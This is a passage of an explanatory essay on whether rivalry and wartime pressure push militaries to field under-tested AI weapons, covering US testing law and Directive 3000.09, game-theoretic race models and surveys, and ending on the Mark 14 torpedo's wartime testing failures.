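# Competitive and wartime pressure to cut safety margins in military AI

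## How militaries test weapons and what AI changes

Military artificial intelligence includes software that picks out vehicles in drone footage, steers munitions, plans supply runs and advises commanders. Armed forces test these systems, as they test rifles and torpedoes, to find faults before those faults kill someone. Testing takes time, and a force that fears falling behind a rival, or is losing soldiers every day, has a reason to test less. When does that pressure lead an armed force to field AI it has not tested enough?

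A military fields a system when it gives it to units that will use it in operations. The system's safety margin consists of the testing, review, design redundancy and limits on use that separate its expected behaviour from a harmful failure. There is no clear answer to how much margin is enough, because delaying a weapon can also lead to deaths. Any weapon that fires carries some risk of striking the wrong people or objects, so the US Department of Defense's policy on autonomy in weapons, *DoD Directive 3000.09* (2023), requires developers to reduce that risk to "acceptable levels" while ensuring the weapon still does its job.

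The United States publishes its testing rules in more detail than most countries, so its system is the easiest to follow from beginning to end.

### From design to fielding

Developmental testing checks whether a new weapon meets its technical specification while it is being designed. For example, it checks whether a seeker locks on at the range in the contract, or whether the software recovers from a lost signal. The contractor that designs the weapon runs these tests with the programme office, the military team that manages the purchase. The under secretary of defense for research and engineering oversees this work on selected programmes.

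A weapon can pass all its earlier tests and still fail when soldiers use it. Operational testing checks whether typical military users can fight with the weapon, according to AcqNotes, a reference site on American defence purchasing. Under the US Department of Defense's *Instruction 5000.98* (2024), trained operators must use the version that units will receive, against the threats they expect to meet, in both mild and extreme natural conditions. Operational test agencies plan and run these trials for the armed services.

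In the standard process for large purchases, described in the Defense Acquisition University's *Major Capability Acquisition (MCA)*, a small production run comes between the two kinds of test. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 10*, the federal law on the armed forces, this run supplies real units for operational testing and lets the factory increase its production rate in an orderly way. Title 10 also forbids a major weapon programme to go beyond the small run until initial operational testing is complete.

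In 1983 Congress also created an operational test office (DOT&E), outside the weapons programmes, to oversee these tests. The office approves the test plan for each major programme in writing. Its director then reports whether the test was adequate and whether the weapon is effective and suitable for combat.

Testing needs an outsider because nearly everyone else involved has a stake in the weapon passing. The contractor earns its money from production, the programme manager answers for schedule and budget, and the service asked for the weapon. They can skew the result without lying, by picking a calm day or seating the company's best technician at the console. The law bars contractor employees from helping conduct the operational test, except in jobs they would also do in combat, and a computer simulation alone does not count as a test. The secretary of defense may attach comments to the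 director's report but cannot edit it before it goes to the committees of Congress. However, the programme's own budget pays for the tests, so managers who have overspent have a motive to argue for fewer.

The statute limits how many weapons may be built before testing ends, but it does not stop the Department of Defense from using the ones it already has. If the department sends a weapon into operations early, the statute requires only that the director report on it "as soon as practicable". These limits also apply only to major programmes, while much military AI is bought through small software contracts or as cheap drones. A department instruction extends operational testing to every purchasing route, including urgent ones, but the department can rewrite that instruction without asking Congress.

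Alongside the trials, safety engineers look for ways the weapon could injure its own users or hit something it should not, and certify that the design keeps those risks low enough. Lawyers review whether the weapon complies with domestic and international law, especially the law of war, and review it again when a service modifies it. A senior acquisition official then weighs the results and decides whether to buy the weapon in quantity and deploy it. That official needs assurance, meaning evidence that justifies confidence that the system will behave as intended in stated conditions.

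### Why AI is harder to test

AI makes it harder to predict whether a weapon that passes a test under stated conditions will work under others. Software that spots tanks in drone images, for example, isn't given written rules for what a tank looks like. Engineers collect thousands of labelled pictures, and a training procedure adjusts the software's internal numbers until its answers match the labels. If all the pictures were taken in summer, the software may have learned the shape of a turret, or it may have learned that a dark angular patch on green ground means "tank". Either version would score well in a careful operational test in August, and the engineers cannot easily tell which one they have by inspecting the numbers. In January, when the tanks are painted white and stand on snow-covered fields, the software may miss them or report dark sheds as tanks.

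The problem in this invented example is a general one. *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking*, a policy memo from the Federation of American Scientists, warns that a model may behave unpredictably under attack or on data unlike its training data, and that the Pentagon lacks standard, enforceable safety benchmarks for AI. The memo gives no measured failure rates, so it is better evidence that the problem exists than of how large it is.

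Showing that a weapon rarely fails takes many trials. Suppose testers want 95 per cent confidence that a system fails less than once in a thousand uses. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of n clean trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ, which drops below 5 per cent only when n reaches about 3/p. Here that means roughly 3,000 trials without a single failure. Thirty clean trials, which would be a lot for an expensive missile, still leave open a failure rate of nearly one in ten. This is true of any weapon, but physics lets engineers use tests of a shell or an engine in the cold and in the heat to infer how it will perform in between. They have much weaker grounds for such inferences with learned software, so a thousand summer trials may provide very little evidence of how it will perform in winter.

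Once enemy tank crews suspect which cues the recogniser uses, they hang nets, park under trees and build decoys. The directive requires testing against adversaries who take realistic countermeasures, but testers can only try the countermeasures they think of.

The obvious fix for the winter failure is to retrain the software on winter pictures, but the new model may get things wrong in summer that the old one got right. The earlier test results apply to the old model, which units no longer use. Department of Defense rules therefore call for testers to recheck earlier data that a later software change may have affected, and Directive 3000.09 requires them to confirm after each change that critical safety features still work. The directive also requires tests to show that a system's algorithms can adapt rapidly to new data. Rapid adaptation is clearly useful in war, but it increases the number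 of versions that need testing. Even an unchanged model can perform worse as the world around it changes, and the Federation of American Scientists memo reports no consensus on how often to retest one.

Testing also has to account for the operator. The same memo describes a programme at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, that developed AI agents for air combat. Expert test pilots could override the software and often did so too early because its tactics looked strange to them, a problem that testing the model alone would not have revealed.

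The US Department of Defense issued *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) on operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems, followed by its *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025). Its developmental testers acknowledge in *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems* that comprehensive testing has become difficult for many AI components and that the methods are "still emerging". Even a military in no hurry would therefore be fielding AI with less test evidence than it would like.

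### Directive 3000.09

Pentagon Directive 3000.09 requires an extra review for weapons that choose their own targets. Ash Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, signed the first version in November 2012, and Kathleen Hicks, who later held the same post, approved the January 2023 reissue.

The directive distinguishes autonomous from semi-autonomous weapons by who selects the target. An autonomous weapon system can, once activated, select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. A semi-autonomous one engages only the individual targets, or the specific group of targets, that an operator has selected. A drone is therefore semi-autonomous if an operator picks the target and terminal guidance software then steers the drone through the last part of its flight. The definition of an autonomous weapon does not mention AI. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons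 Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* points out that the Israeli Harpy, which hunted radar emitters in the early 1990s, arguably qualifies.

Both kinds of weapon must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive doesn't define "appropriate", and American diplomats told the United Nations in 2016 that this was deliberate, because the right level depends on the setting. Other requirements are firmer. Every such weapon must go through realistic developmental and operational testing, however the military buys it. It must also finish an attack within the time and area the commander intended or, if it can't, break off or ask the operator.

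Most autonomous weapons also need senior approval twice. Before formal development, the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all agree. Before fielding, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment takes the research under secretary's place. At that second review the officials check, among other things, that:

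- testers have assessed the weapon under realistic conditions, including enemy action;
- engineers can reprogram it fast enough to correct unintended behaviour;
- operators can understand it and switch its functions on and off;
- lawyers have completed their review, and someone is monitoring for changes in how and where units use it.

Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from the senior review. So are supervised systems that defend bases, crewed vehicles or drones by shooting at objects such as incoming missiles, and systems that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment.

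The first exemption depends on how the service intends to use the weapon. Just Security describes Anduril's Altius drones, which can reportedly carry out a whole mission alone. Operators run them as semi-autonomous weapons, with a person approving each strike, but a change of settings or orders could take such a drone outside the exemption. It can also be hard to tell what the exemption covers. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific group, while a model of tank does not. But if a swarm sets out after a formation that scouts saw twenty minutes earlier, and the tanks have scattered by the time it arrives, it is unclear whether the swarm may hunt them one by one.

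The directive does not ban any weapon. Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official responsible for the 2023 revision, said so and called the revision "not a major policy change", according to Breaking Defense's *DoD's update to autonomous weapons policy accounts for AI's 'dramatic' future role*. Many people had read the 2012 version differently. Kahn (2023), in *Decoding the Defense Department's Updated Directive on Autonomous Weapons*, recalls that Human Rights Watch hailed it as a moratorium, while some Pentagon leaders saw it as a bureaucratic barrier. As of 2019, no weapon was known to have gone through the senior review, and Kahn had seen no sign of change by March 2023.

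The revision was 24 pages long, up from 15, and added a flowchart and a working group to prepare the paperwork (Breaking Defense, 2023). It also stated explicitly that an old weapon needs review if an upgrade makes it autonomous, and it applied the department's ethical principles to weapons that use AI. Human Rights Watch (2023) judged the revision an inadequate response to the dangers. That criticism is fair if the goal is a prohibition, but the Pentagon did not set out to write one.

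A directive is also easier to change than a statute. President Trump's order to speed up military AI gave the Pentagon 90 days to update this directive (Weaver, *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*, June 2026).

### How a margin shrinks

An armed force can cut into the safety margin in several ways, and they do not look alike from outside.

- Testers run fewer trials, or run them only in easy conditions. The weapon's record may even look better, since fewer trials turn up fewer faults.
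- Officials waive a review. In "urgent military need" the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review under Directive 3000.09. The waiver clause does not reach the directive's separate testing requirements, so those still apply on paper.
- Leaders shrink the test offices. The rules stay as they were, with fewer people to design trials, watch them and argue with the programme.
- The department produces and deploys a weapon while engineers are still designing and testing it, a practice known as concurrency. Units then discover the faults, and engineers have to fix weapons that are already in service.
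- Units use a system more widely than anyone tested it, as when a recogniser that passed its trials in open desert goes to work over a city.

A military can shorten a test without reducing the safety margin if the resulting evidence is just as strong. The Department of Defense encourages its testers to reuse good data from contractors and military exercises, and to use statistical methods that get more information from each trial. Because such methods save time without weakening the evidence, a cut should be measured by how much assurance the military gave up rather than by how many days it saved.

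Wider use is the hardest of the five to spot. A waiver needs a signature and cuts to an office show up in a budget, but a commander who uses a tested system against a new kind of target may leave no record of the decision. Directive 3000.09 requires commanders to use these weapons in ways consistent with their testing and certification, but compliance depends on someone in the chain of command knowing what the tests covered.

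## The argument that rivalry drives safety down

Any of these cuts can come from impatience or a tight budget. The argument about rivalry is that armed forces will make them even when their leaders would rather not, because a rival might. Writers on AI call the outcome a race to the bottom: each side lowers its safety standard because the other might, and both end up worse off. The argument has four premises:

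- Safety costs time or performance. A winter of extra trials is a winter in which units do without the weapon, and a drone that breaks off its attack whenever its software is unsure will miss some real targets.
- Being second is costly. The side that fields a good weapon later may lose soldiers, territory or bargaining power in the meantime.
- Each side doubts the other's restraint. Neither can inspect the other's test ranges, so neither can rely on a promise to test thoroughly.
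- Some of the harm falls on others. A faulty weapon may kill its own crew, but it may also kill civilians or the rival's soldiers, and the officials who cut the tests rarely pay for it themselves.

It is easier to see how much each premise matters with some numbers.

### A worked example

Two hostile states are each about to field a new AI weapon, and each can test it fully or cut testing short. If only one state cuts testing short, it fields its weapon first and gains 6, while its rival loses 6. If both make the same choice, neither gets ahead. Cutting testing short also adds a 20 per cent chance of a failure that causes a loss of L. Only the relative sizes of these numbers matter.

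Suppose L is 20 and the state that owns the weapon bears all of it. Short testing then lowers that state's score by 0.2 × 20 = 4 on average. Against a rival that tests fully, a state scores 0 by testing fully and 6 − 4 = 2 by testing short. Against a rival that tests short, it scores −6 by testing fully and −4 by testing short. Short testing is better in both cases, so both states choose it and each scores −4, although each would have scored 0 if both had tested fully. This is a prisoner's dilemma.

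If L rises to 40, the average loss from short testing is 8. That is more than the 6 at stake, so full testing is the better choice whatever the rival does. Neither state cuts its tests, even though they are as hostile as before.

Finally, suppose L stays at 40 but the rival bears half of it, as might happen if a drone's mistake started an exchange of fire. A state that tests short now expects to lose only 4 from its own failures, so testing short is again the better choice. But when both states do it, each also loses 4 from the other's failures and ends at −8.

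| Cost of a failure | Own choice | Score if rival tests fully | Score if rival tests short |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20, all on the owner | Full | 0 | −6 |
| 20, all on the owner | Short | 2 | −4 |
| 40, all on the owner | Full | 0 | −6 |
| 40, all on the owner | Short | −2 | −8 |
| 40, half on the rival | Full | 0 | −10 |
| 40, half on the rival | Short | 2 | −8 |

In this example, a state cuts testing short whenever its own share of the loss is below 30, because 20 per cent of 30 is 6. The result depends on the size of the loss and who bears it, so we should expect rivalry to reduce testing most where failures are small or mostly hurt someone else.

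The same calculation applies to people inside a state. An official who gets the credit for early fielding and none of the blame for a failure has a reason to cut testing short even without a rival, so a skipped test is weak evidence of rivalry on its own.

The states also have to know that the risk is 20 per cent, which they would learn by testing. If both guess 5 per cent when L is 40 and each bears its own losses, each expects to lose only 2 on average from short testing. Both therefore test short, and each ends at −8 on average.

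In these versions, each state's best choice is the same whatever its rival does, so even a guarantee that the rival would test fully would change neither state's choice. Doubt about the rival starts to matter if getting ahead is worth only 2 while falling behind is still worth −6, as might be true for a state that mainly wants to avoid defeat. With L at 20 and each state bearing its own losses, each does best by matching its rival. Full testing is the better response to full testing (0 rather than −2), and short testing is the better response to short testing (−4 rather than −6). A state should now cut its tests only if it thinks the rival is more likely than not to do so. A false rumour that the rival is cutting tests could therefore start a race that a credible inspection could stop.

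Researchers disagree about which of these games states are playing. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), which models two states deciding whether to pursue superintelligence, cites work by Katzke and Futerman and by Young arguing that the AI race is a trust dilemma, like the last version, and not a prisoner's dilemma. They argue that racing makes great-power war and loss of control so much more likely that restraint is the only sound policy if both sides adopt it. This is plausible for superintelligence but much less obvious for a drone's target recogniser, whose failures neither state would regard as a threat to its existence.

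### The alignment tax in defence

The 6 in the example is what a state gives up by testing fully when its rival does not. AI researchers call this kind of loss the alignment tax, which is the extra time and money spent, or the performance lost, in making an AI system safe and faithful to its users' intent. For a military recogniser, it includes collecting winter pictures, running thousands of trials and repeating many of them after each retraining. It can also include a permanent loss of performance, for instance if the weapon has to wait for an operator's approval before it fires.

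*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) applies the alignment tax to rivalry between states. In its model, a state's security depends on its capability relative to its opponent's, and alignment work slows the growth of that capability. A state that slows down alone becomes less secure, so each side cuts alignment to the lowest level it can get away with. This conclusion follows almost directly from the assumptions that states care more about relative capability than about absolute safety and that all alignment work slows capability growth.

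Some of that work makes a weapon better at its job, and armed forces value reliable weapons. A recogniser that mistakes sheds for tanks wastes munitions, so fixing it is hardly a burden. The burden that matters is the one left after subtracting these benefits. If better test methods cut the 6 in the example to 3, full testing would be the better choice at L = 20, because short testing would still carry a penalty of 4. The two states would not need to trust each other or sign an agreement.

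### Enmity and the number of competitors

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled how far competition can reduce safety when everything depends on finishing first. In their model, several teams race to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

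A team that successfully builds a working AI gets 1, and every team gets 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival succeeds, a losing team gets 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. Enmity ranges from 0, where teams don't care who wins, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

The model's solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can do better by changing only its own. In the simplest case, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Suppose one team lowers its safety level s by a tiny amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. But with n teams, it would have won anyway 1/n of the time, and in those cases the cut raises the chance of disaster by ε. The gain and the loss balance at s = μ/(en), or at total safety (s = 1) if that formula gives more than 1.

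With two teams, full enmity and μ = 1, each team settles at half safety and the race ends in disaster half the time. With five teams, it ends in disaster 80 per cent of the time. If the two teams halve their enmity, the risk disappears. A larger μ also makes the race safer, because skill then counts for more relative to corner-cutting. This is worrying for armed forces that build on the same commercial AI models, since a shorter test schedule may be one of the few ways left to get ahead.

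Adding teams can reduce the risk if each team knows only its own capability and μ is large, because only weak teams then take big gambles and a weak team rarely beats a large field. By contrast, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites a more intuitive finding by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, that splitting an industry into more competitors shifts a fixed pool of resources towards speed.

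### What rivals know about each other

Armstrong and his co-authors were surprised to find that information about capabilities makes the race in their model more dangerous. For two teams with full enmity and μ = 2, their formulas give a chance of disaster of zero if neither team knows any capabilities, 33 per cent if each knows only its own, and 42 per cent if both know both. In the last case, the leader knows the size of its lead and keeps only as much safety as that lead allows, so a narrow lead means very little safety.

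This result depends on the best score always winning. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck through a parameter m, called decisiveness, that sets how reliably a lead turns into victory. A state whose score is 0.1 ahead after its safety effort is subtracted wins 62 per cent of the time at m = 5 and 88 per cent at m = 20. More decisive races are usually more dangerous because a small cut in safety then greatly improves the odds of winning.

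States may now learn through openness that they are far apart and relax, or that they are nearly level and cut safety. In an example with high enmity, Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public knowledge of capabilities is riskier than private knowledge only when m is above about 6. They illustrate the second effect with the space race. The public launch of Sputnik in 1957 showed the United States that it had a close rival and pushed it to speed up. The case fits, but it is better evidence that states hurried than that they skipped safety work.

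In both of these models, each side chooses its safety level once. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) instead models two firms that can watch each other and change speed at any time. Safety research advances at a steady rate, and if the leading firm gets ahead of it, both firms face a risk of a disaster that would permanently end their profits. The firms race when this risk is low, but racing at full speed forever is no longer an equilibrium when it is high. At intermediate levels of risk, both racing and mutual restraint are stable, and each firm can hold back because it expects the other to race if it speeds up first.

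The two cut-offs between these cases are (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α. The speed of safety research as a fraction of the fastest possible development is g, α is how strongly a firm's own progress raises its profits, and β is how strongly its rival's progress lowers them. If α = 2 and β = 1, the cut-offs are 0.5 and 1.0 when safety research moves at half the maximum speed, and 0.1 and 0.2 when it moves at nine-tenths. Faster safety research therefore makes restraint possible at lower levels of danger.

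Secrecy does harm in this model because the longer a firm can hide its progress, the bigger the lead it can build before its rival responds. In the middle range, a long enough delay makes restraint collapse. This reverses the result in *Racing to the Precipice* because firms here can use information to respond to each other, as well as to work out how much safety they can give up. Fudenberg and Koh wrote about companies but think their results might apply to the United States and China. Armed forces compete over decades, which fits this model better than one in which each side chooses only once. However, they hide their software well. A failed targeting program would also rarely end the contest for both sides, and in the model a danger that small leads to racing.

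### The side that is behind

In the preliminary paper *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) find that whether a losing state is the most likely to gamble with safety depends on how strongly it wants to avoid losing and whether it has a real chance of winning.

In the model, two states gain knowledge of a technology in three steps, and at the last step they can use it without risk. Before then, a state can wait, field the most powerful version it can build, or field a weaker version that it understands better. Each state's payoff is −1 if there is a disaster. Otherwise, the winner's payoff is 0 and the loser's is −e, where e is less than 1.

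A laggard still on the first step has no safer version to field. If enmity is high and its crude version has a decent chance of winning, it fields that version, and the overall risk falls if it catches up. If enmity is moderate or the crude version has almost no chance of winning, it waits, and the risk rises when the race becomes close. The leader may also field its system early, partly to end the race before the laggard causes a disaster that hurts them both.

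In the same model, safety research can make a disaster more likely. In one example with low enmity, both states field their most powerful versions at every stage if the risk of disaster per attempt is below about 17 per cent. Between 17 and 20 per cent the laggard holds off, and above 20 per cent the leader waits too. Cutting the risk per attempt from 21 to 16 per cent could therefore raise the overall risk. Once the risk per attempt is low enough, further improvements always help. They start to help sooner when enmity is high, because the states would have taken the gamble anyway.

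Most of this still holds when a failure harms only the state that caused it. Stafford and colleagues find that fear of losing is enough to make both states take risks that leave them worse off, as happens in the worked example at L = 20.

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) analysed the choices of 338 online participants paired as rival companies in a race. In each round, a player chose either safe development, which moved them one step, or unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds and then ended at random, and whoever was ahead won a prize. The more often a winner had chosen unsafe development, the more likely they were to lose everything they had earned, up to a maximum chance of 10, 60 or 90 per cent depending on the group.

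The best predictor of a player's choice was the rival's last move. For a player who was level with the rival and had just played safe, the odds of playing unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just played unsafe. The results did not support the researchers' predictions that players would be more careful at 90 per cent than at 60, and that people's general appetite for risk would predict their choices.

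The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. Players who were behind took more risks, but the effect was barely significant in one version of the full analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). The researchers had not planned these tests in advance. Every player also had a rival, so the experiment cannot show whether people would have been more careful without one.

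Language models disagree about such choices too. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a benchmark built on game theory, asked models to advise a defence minister whose laboratories were already flying prototype autonomous strike drones and who was negotiating with the country's main rival over the future of such weapons. Grok 4.1 Fast chose to accelerate and Claude Opus 4.5 chose to limit, although the scenario was a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by accelerating whatever the other does. One answer from each model is only anecdotal evidence, but it suggests that a ministry's choice of AI adviser could affect the advice it gets.

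### Where the models fit military AI badly

The three models of technology races between teams or states all have a single prize big enough to change the balance of power. Most military AI, however, arrives as a long series of modest improvements, such as a better recogniser or a faster planning tool. Emery-Xu and colleagues say that a new fighter jet or tank should prompt little corner-cutting even against a bitter rival, because losing that race is only slightly worse than winning it. In peacetime the same should be true of a slightly better drone. In wartime, though, a brigade that waits six months for the drone loses people every week, so being second does serious harm even when the improvement is small.

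In the basic versions of Armstrong's and Emery-Xu's models, only the winner can cause a disaster, but in practice both sides field weapons that can fail. When Emery-Xu and colleagues extend their model so that the loser's safety also matters, states generally cut corners more, because each gets only part of the benefit of its own care. Real contests also have more than two players. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), which also models a two-sided race, acknowledges that private companies and smaller states may compete too.

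More seriously, these models treat a state as one player who knows the odds. The people in a weapons programme have competing interests, and they order tests because they don't know the odds. The models are useful for showing when rivalry could lead a sensible government to cut safety, but they can't establish whether rivalry was the reason in any particular case.

### Belief in a race

States can also behave as if they were racing when, by the usual definition, they are not. Paul Scharre, an analyst at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, argued this in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021). He used the political scientist Michael Wallace's definition, in which competition between two rivals makes their military spending grow abnormally fast. Spending normally grows by 4 to 5 per cent a year, but in an arms race it grows by more than 10 per cent and sometimes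 by as much as 25. American military spending on AI was then under 1 per cent of the defence budget, far too little to count as an arms race. Scharre added that AI is not a weapon and has more in common with electricity or the combustion engine.

Scharre still thought that belief in a race was dangerous, because it could lead armed forces to field AI without proper testing. A spending test would not detect this, since skipping trials costs nothing and may save money. The argument works best in the version of the worked example where a state cuts its tests only if it expects its rival to do so. In that version, a minister who announces an arms race can help cause one, and Scharre accordingly advised governments to avoid such claims.

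Armed forces have reasons to resist pressure to cut safety margins, because they want weapons they can trust. But Scharre points out that they are also used to accidents. From 2006 to 2020, more than 5,000 American service members died in accidents outside combat, nearly a third of all deaths in the forces. He cites the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft with tilting rotors, as an example of the harm haste can do. Under schedule pressure, the programme flew only 33 of 103 planned tests of vortex ring state, a condition in which a rotor loses lift as it sinks into its own downwash. That condition later caused a crash in April 2000 that killed 19 people.

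The V-22 shows that an armed force will skip tests to save time, but it is poor evidence that rivalry is the cause, because the programme's manager said that "meeting a funding deadline" had mattered more than doing all the testing they could. Scharre's examples of competition having this effect are commercial: self-driving cars and airline autopilots. Even there, he says only that it "may have" played a role. He gives no case of a military AI system that failed because its owner feared a rival.

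He shows that a slow military bureaucracy can still rush. The F-35 fighter took 25 years to get from conception to its first operational deployment, yet it went into production before its first test flight.

There is better evidence that belief in a rival increases public support for AI weapons. In a Gallup poll of 3,128 American adults in spring 2025, 39 per cent supported developing them and 48 per cent opposed it, according to Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025). Support rose to 53 per cent if another country was building them. The poll was about building such weapons, though, and people who want them may still want them tested.

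People who work in national security seem less keen on speed. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues surveyed more than 100 of them for *AI and the Future of National Security* (2026), and their preferred balance between speed and safety leaned towards caution. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), 61 per cent of respondents put the risk of an AI catastrophe at or above the level they would accept to keep America's lead. One respondent still expected safety to remain a low priority. People in a prisoner's dilemma would also want caution and expect not to get it, but this respondent blamed domestic pressure to deregulate and the lack of a clear risk assessment, and did not mention a rival.

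### A race without a finish line

The law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) object to the race metaphor itself in *The AI Race Isn't Real*. They argue that military AI has no end point like the Moon landing in the space race. Each side will keep adding capabilities, and neither could win for good without conquering or permanently disabling the other. They also argue that a lead in AI doesn't last, because knowledge leaks. OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek had a comparable model four months later. Developing AI faster may just show the rival what to build. They accept that some leads last, such as those in stealth aircraft and the machines that make advanced chips, but those depend on factories and hard-won manufacturing skill, which are much harder to copy than software.

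If they are right, models that assume a single great prize lose much of their force, and so do policies based on that assumption. Arbel and Tokson include among these the view of Pete Hegseth, the US secretary of defense, that moving too slowly is riskier than "imperfect alignment". The smaller argument in the worked example survives, however, because it needs only a temporary advantage, and a four-month lead is very long at the front even if it is short in a decades-long rivalry. A rivalry with no end point also leaves room for the restraint that Fudenberg and Koh describe, in which each side holds back because it will have to deal with the other again.

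Arbel and Tokson's main worry is that talk of a race erodes safety, either by creating real pressure or by giving companies "a convenient alibi" for neglecting it. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) puts more weight on the alibi. It argues that promoters of military AI use fear of China, and loose comparisons with the nuclear arms race, to replace rigorous evaluation with general benchmarks that reveal little about how a system performs in use. An official's explanation is therefore weak evidence of why tests were skipped. The V-22's manager blamed a funding deadline, but someone who skipped the same tests today could say that China left them no choice. Distinguishing real pressure from an alibi requires finding out what the officials knew about the rival at the time, and whether they would have had the same deadline without it.

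## The Mark 14 torpedo and the M16 rifle

The combat failures of the Mark 14 torpedo and the M16 rifle show how hard it is to separate war from the other causes of inadequate testing. The Mark 14 was the main weapon of US submarines against Japan from December 1941, and for almost two years it often passed under its target, exploded early or hit without exploding. The M16 jammed on American soldiers and Marines in Vietnam in 1966 and 1967. Official histories and inquiries into both failures document much of what the people responsible knew at the time.

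### A torpedo that ran too deep

The Mark 14 measured its depth from the water pressure at a small port in its skin and moved its rudders until that pressure matched the depth the crew had set. The designers had put the port in the tapered tail, close to the rudders. When the torpedo was moving, the water flowing past its tail exerted less pressure than still water at the same depth. The mechanism therefore measured a depth shallower than the true one and steered the torpedo down.

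F. J. Milford explains the physics in a history for the Naval Submarine League. At the nose of a torpedo, the flow adds as much pressure as 39 feet of depth would at a speed of 30 knots, and 88 feet at 45 knots. The error at the tail was much smaller and in the opposite direction, but a ninth of the nose figure at 45 knots would still be about 10 feet. The error grows with the square of speed, so it is nearly twice as large at the Mark 14's 46 knots as at 33 knots.

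Engineers at the Naval Torpedo Station in Newport, Rhode Island, tested torpedoes for the Bureau of Ordnance, the Navy's weapons department, and checked depth with a recorder in the test torpedo. Like the torpedo's faulty depth-control mechanism, the recorder worked by water pressure. It sat where the flow lowered its reading by almost the same amount, so the two readings matched. Both instruments read correctly in a tank of still water. The station sometimes fired torpedoes through nets and measured the height of the holes, which gave an independent check. But nets sag and drift, and the engineers trusted the recorder when the two methods disagreed, according to *Torpedoes*, a chapter of the Navy's official history of the bureau.

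The warhead's weight pushed the torpedo deeper too. For tests, Newport replaced the warhead with a buoyant head so that crews could recover the torpedo. The bureau kept enlarging the real warhead, from 507 pounds of TNT to 668 pounds of a stronger explosive called Torpex, so the test torpedo became less and less like the one submarines fired. Fleet exercises didn't reveal the problem either, because crews set practice torpedoes to pass beneath the target and nobody measured how far beneath.

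The bureau had warnings about its torpedoes. In 1938 half of them failed in a destroyer exercise off Coronado, California, and many came up with mud on their heads from hitting the bottom, 90 feet down. The officer the bureau sent to investigate gave more weight to signs of poor maintenance. In October 1941 Newport's tests suggested the Mark 14 ran four feet too deep, but the bureau did not tell the submarine commands until the following spring.

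By then captains suspected that the error was larger. On 20 June 1942 Rear Admiral Charles Lockwood, who commanded submarines in the Southwest Pacific, had one of them fire at a fishing net in Frenchman Bay, Australia. The torpedo was set to run at 10 feet but cut the net at 25. After two more shots the next day, his staff put the average error at 11 feet. Submarines had already fired more than 800 torpedoes in combat, a year's production according to *H-008-3* (Cox, 2017). The bureau objected to Lockwood's methods until Admiral Ernest King, the head of the Navy, intervened. On 1 August the bureau told the fleet that the Mark 14 ran 10 feet too deep, and crews could then set their torpedoes shallower to compensate.

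### An exploder that fired early

Warships carry armour on their sides but little underneath, so an explosion below a ship can break its keel. The Navy developed a secret device, the Mark 6 exploder, to detonate torpedoes there. A steel hull distorts the earth's magnetic field, and as the torpedo passed through the distortion, a coil in the exploder produced a small voltage that triggered the firing pin.

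The exploder's coil responded to changes in the horizontal part of the magnetic field. At Newport, Rhode Island, the earth's field points steeply downwards, so the horizontal part changes fastest almost directly beneath a ship's keel. Nearer the equator, where much of the Pacific war took place, the field is flatter, so the change is weaker and less closely centred under the keel. An exploder that worked off Newport could therefore fire too soon, or not at all, off New Guinea.

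Before the war, the Navy tested the exploder with live warheads only in 1926. *Torpedoes* describes the shot on 8 May that sank an old submarine hulk. The Submarine Review's *A New Perspective* also describes a second shot, which passed under the hulk without exploding. With one success in two shots, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the true success rate runs from about 1 to 99 per cent. The Navy later fired about a hundred practice torpedoes near the equator, but these carried instruments in place of warheads.

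Deep running had partly hidden this fault, because many torpedoes passed too far below the hull for the exploder to sense it. Once crews set them shallower, torpedoes began to explode as much as 50 feet short of the ship, which could look like a hit through a periscope. Submariners thought about 10 per cent of their torpedoes exploded early, while the bureau, working from combat reports, put the figure at no more than 2 per cent. On 9 April 1943 the submarine *Tunny* fired ten torpedoes at three Japanese aircraft carriers from about 880 yards, and her crew heard seven explosions. All seven had come too early, and the only damage was light damage to one carrier.

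Nearly all the captains who suspected the exploder asked to switch off its magnetic part. Their superiors refused, but some captains did it anyway. According to Cox, they then exaggerated the size of their targets in their reports to explain why they had used so many torpedoes. The Navy was losing the evidence it needed to find the fault.

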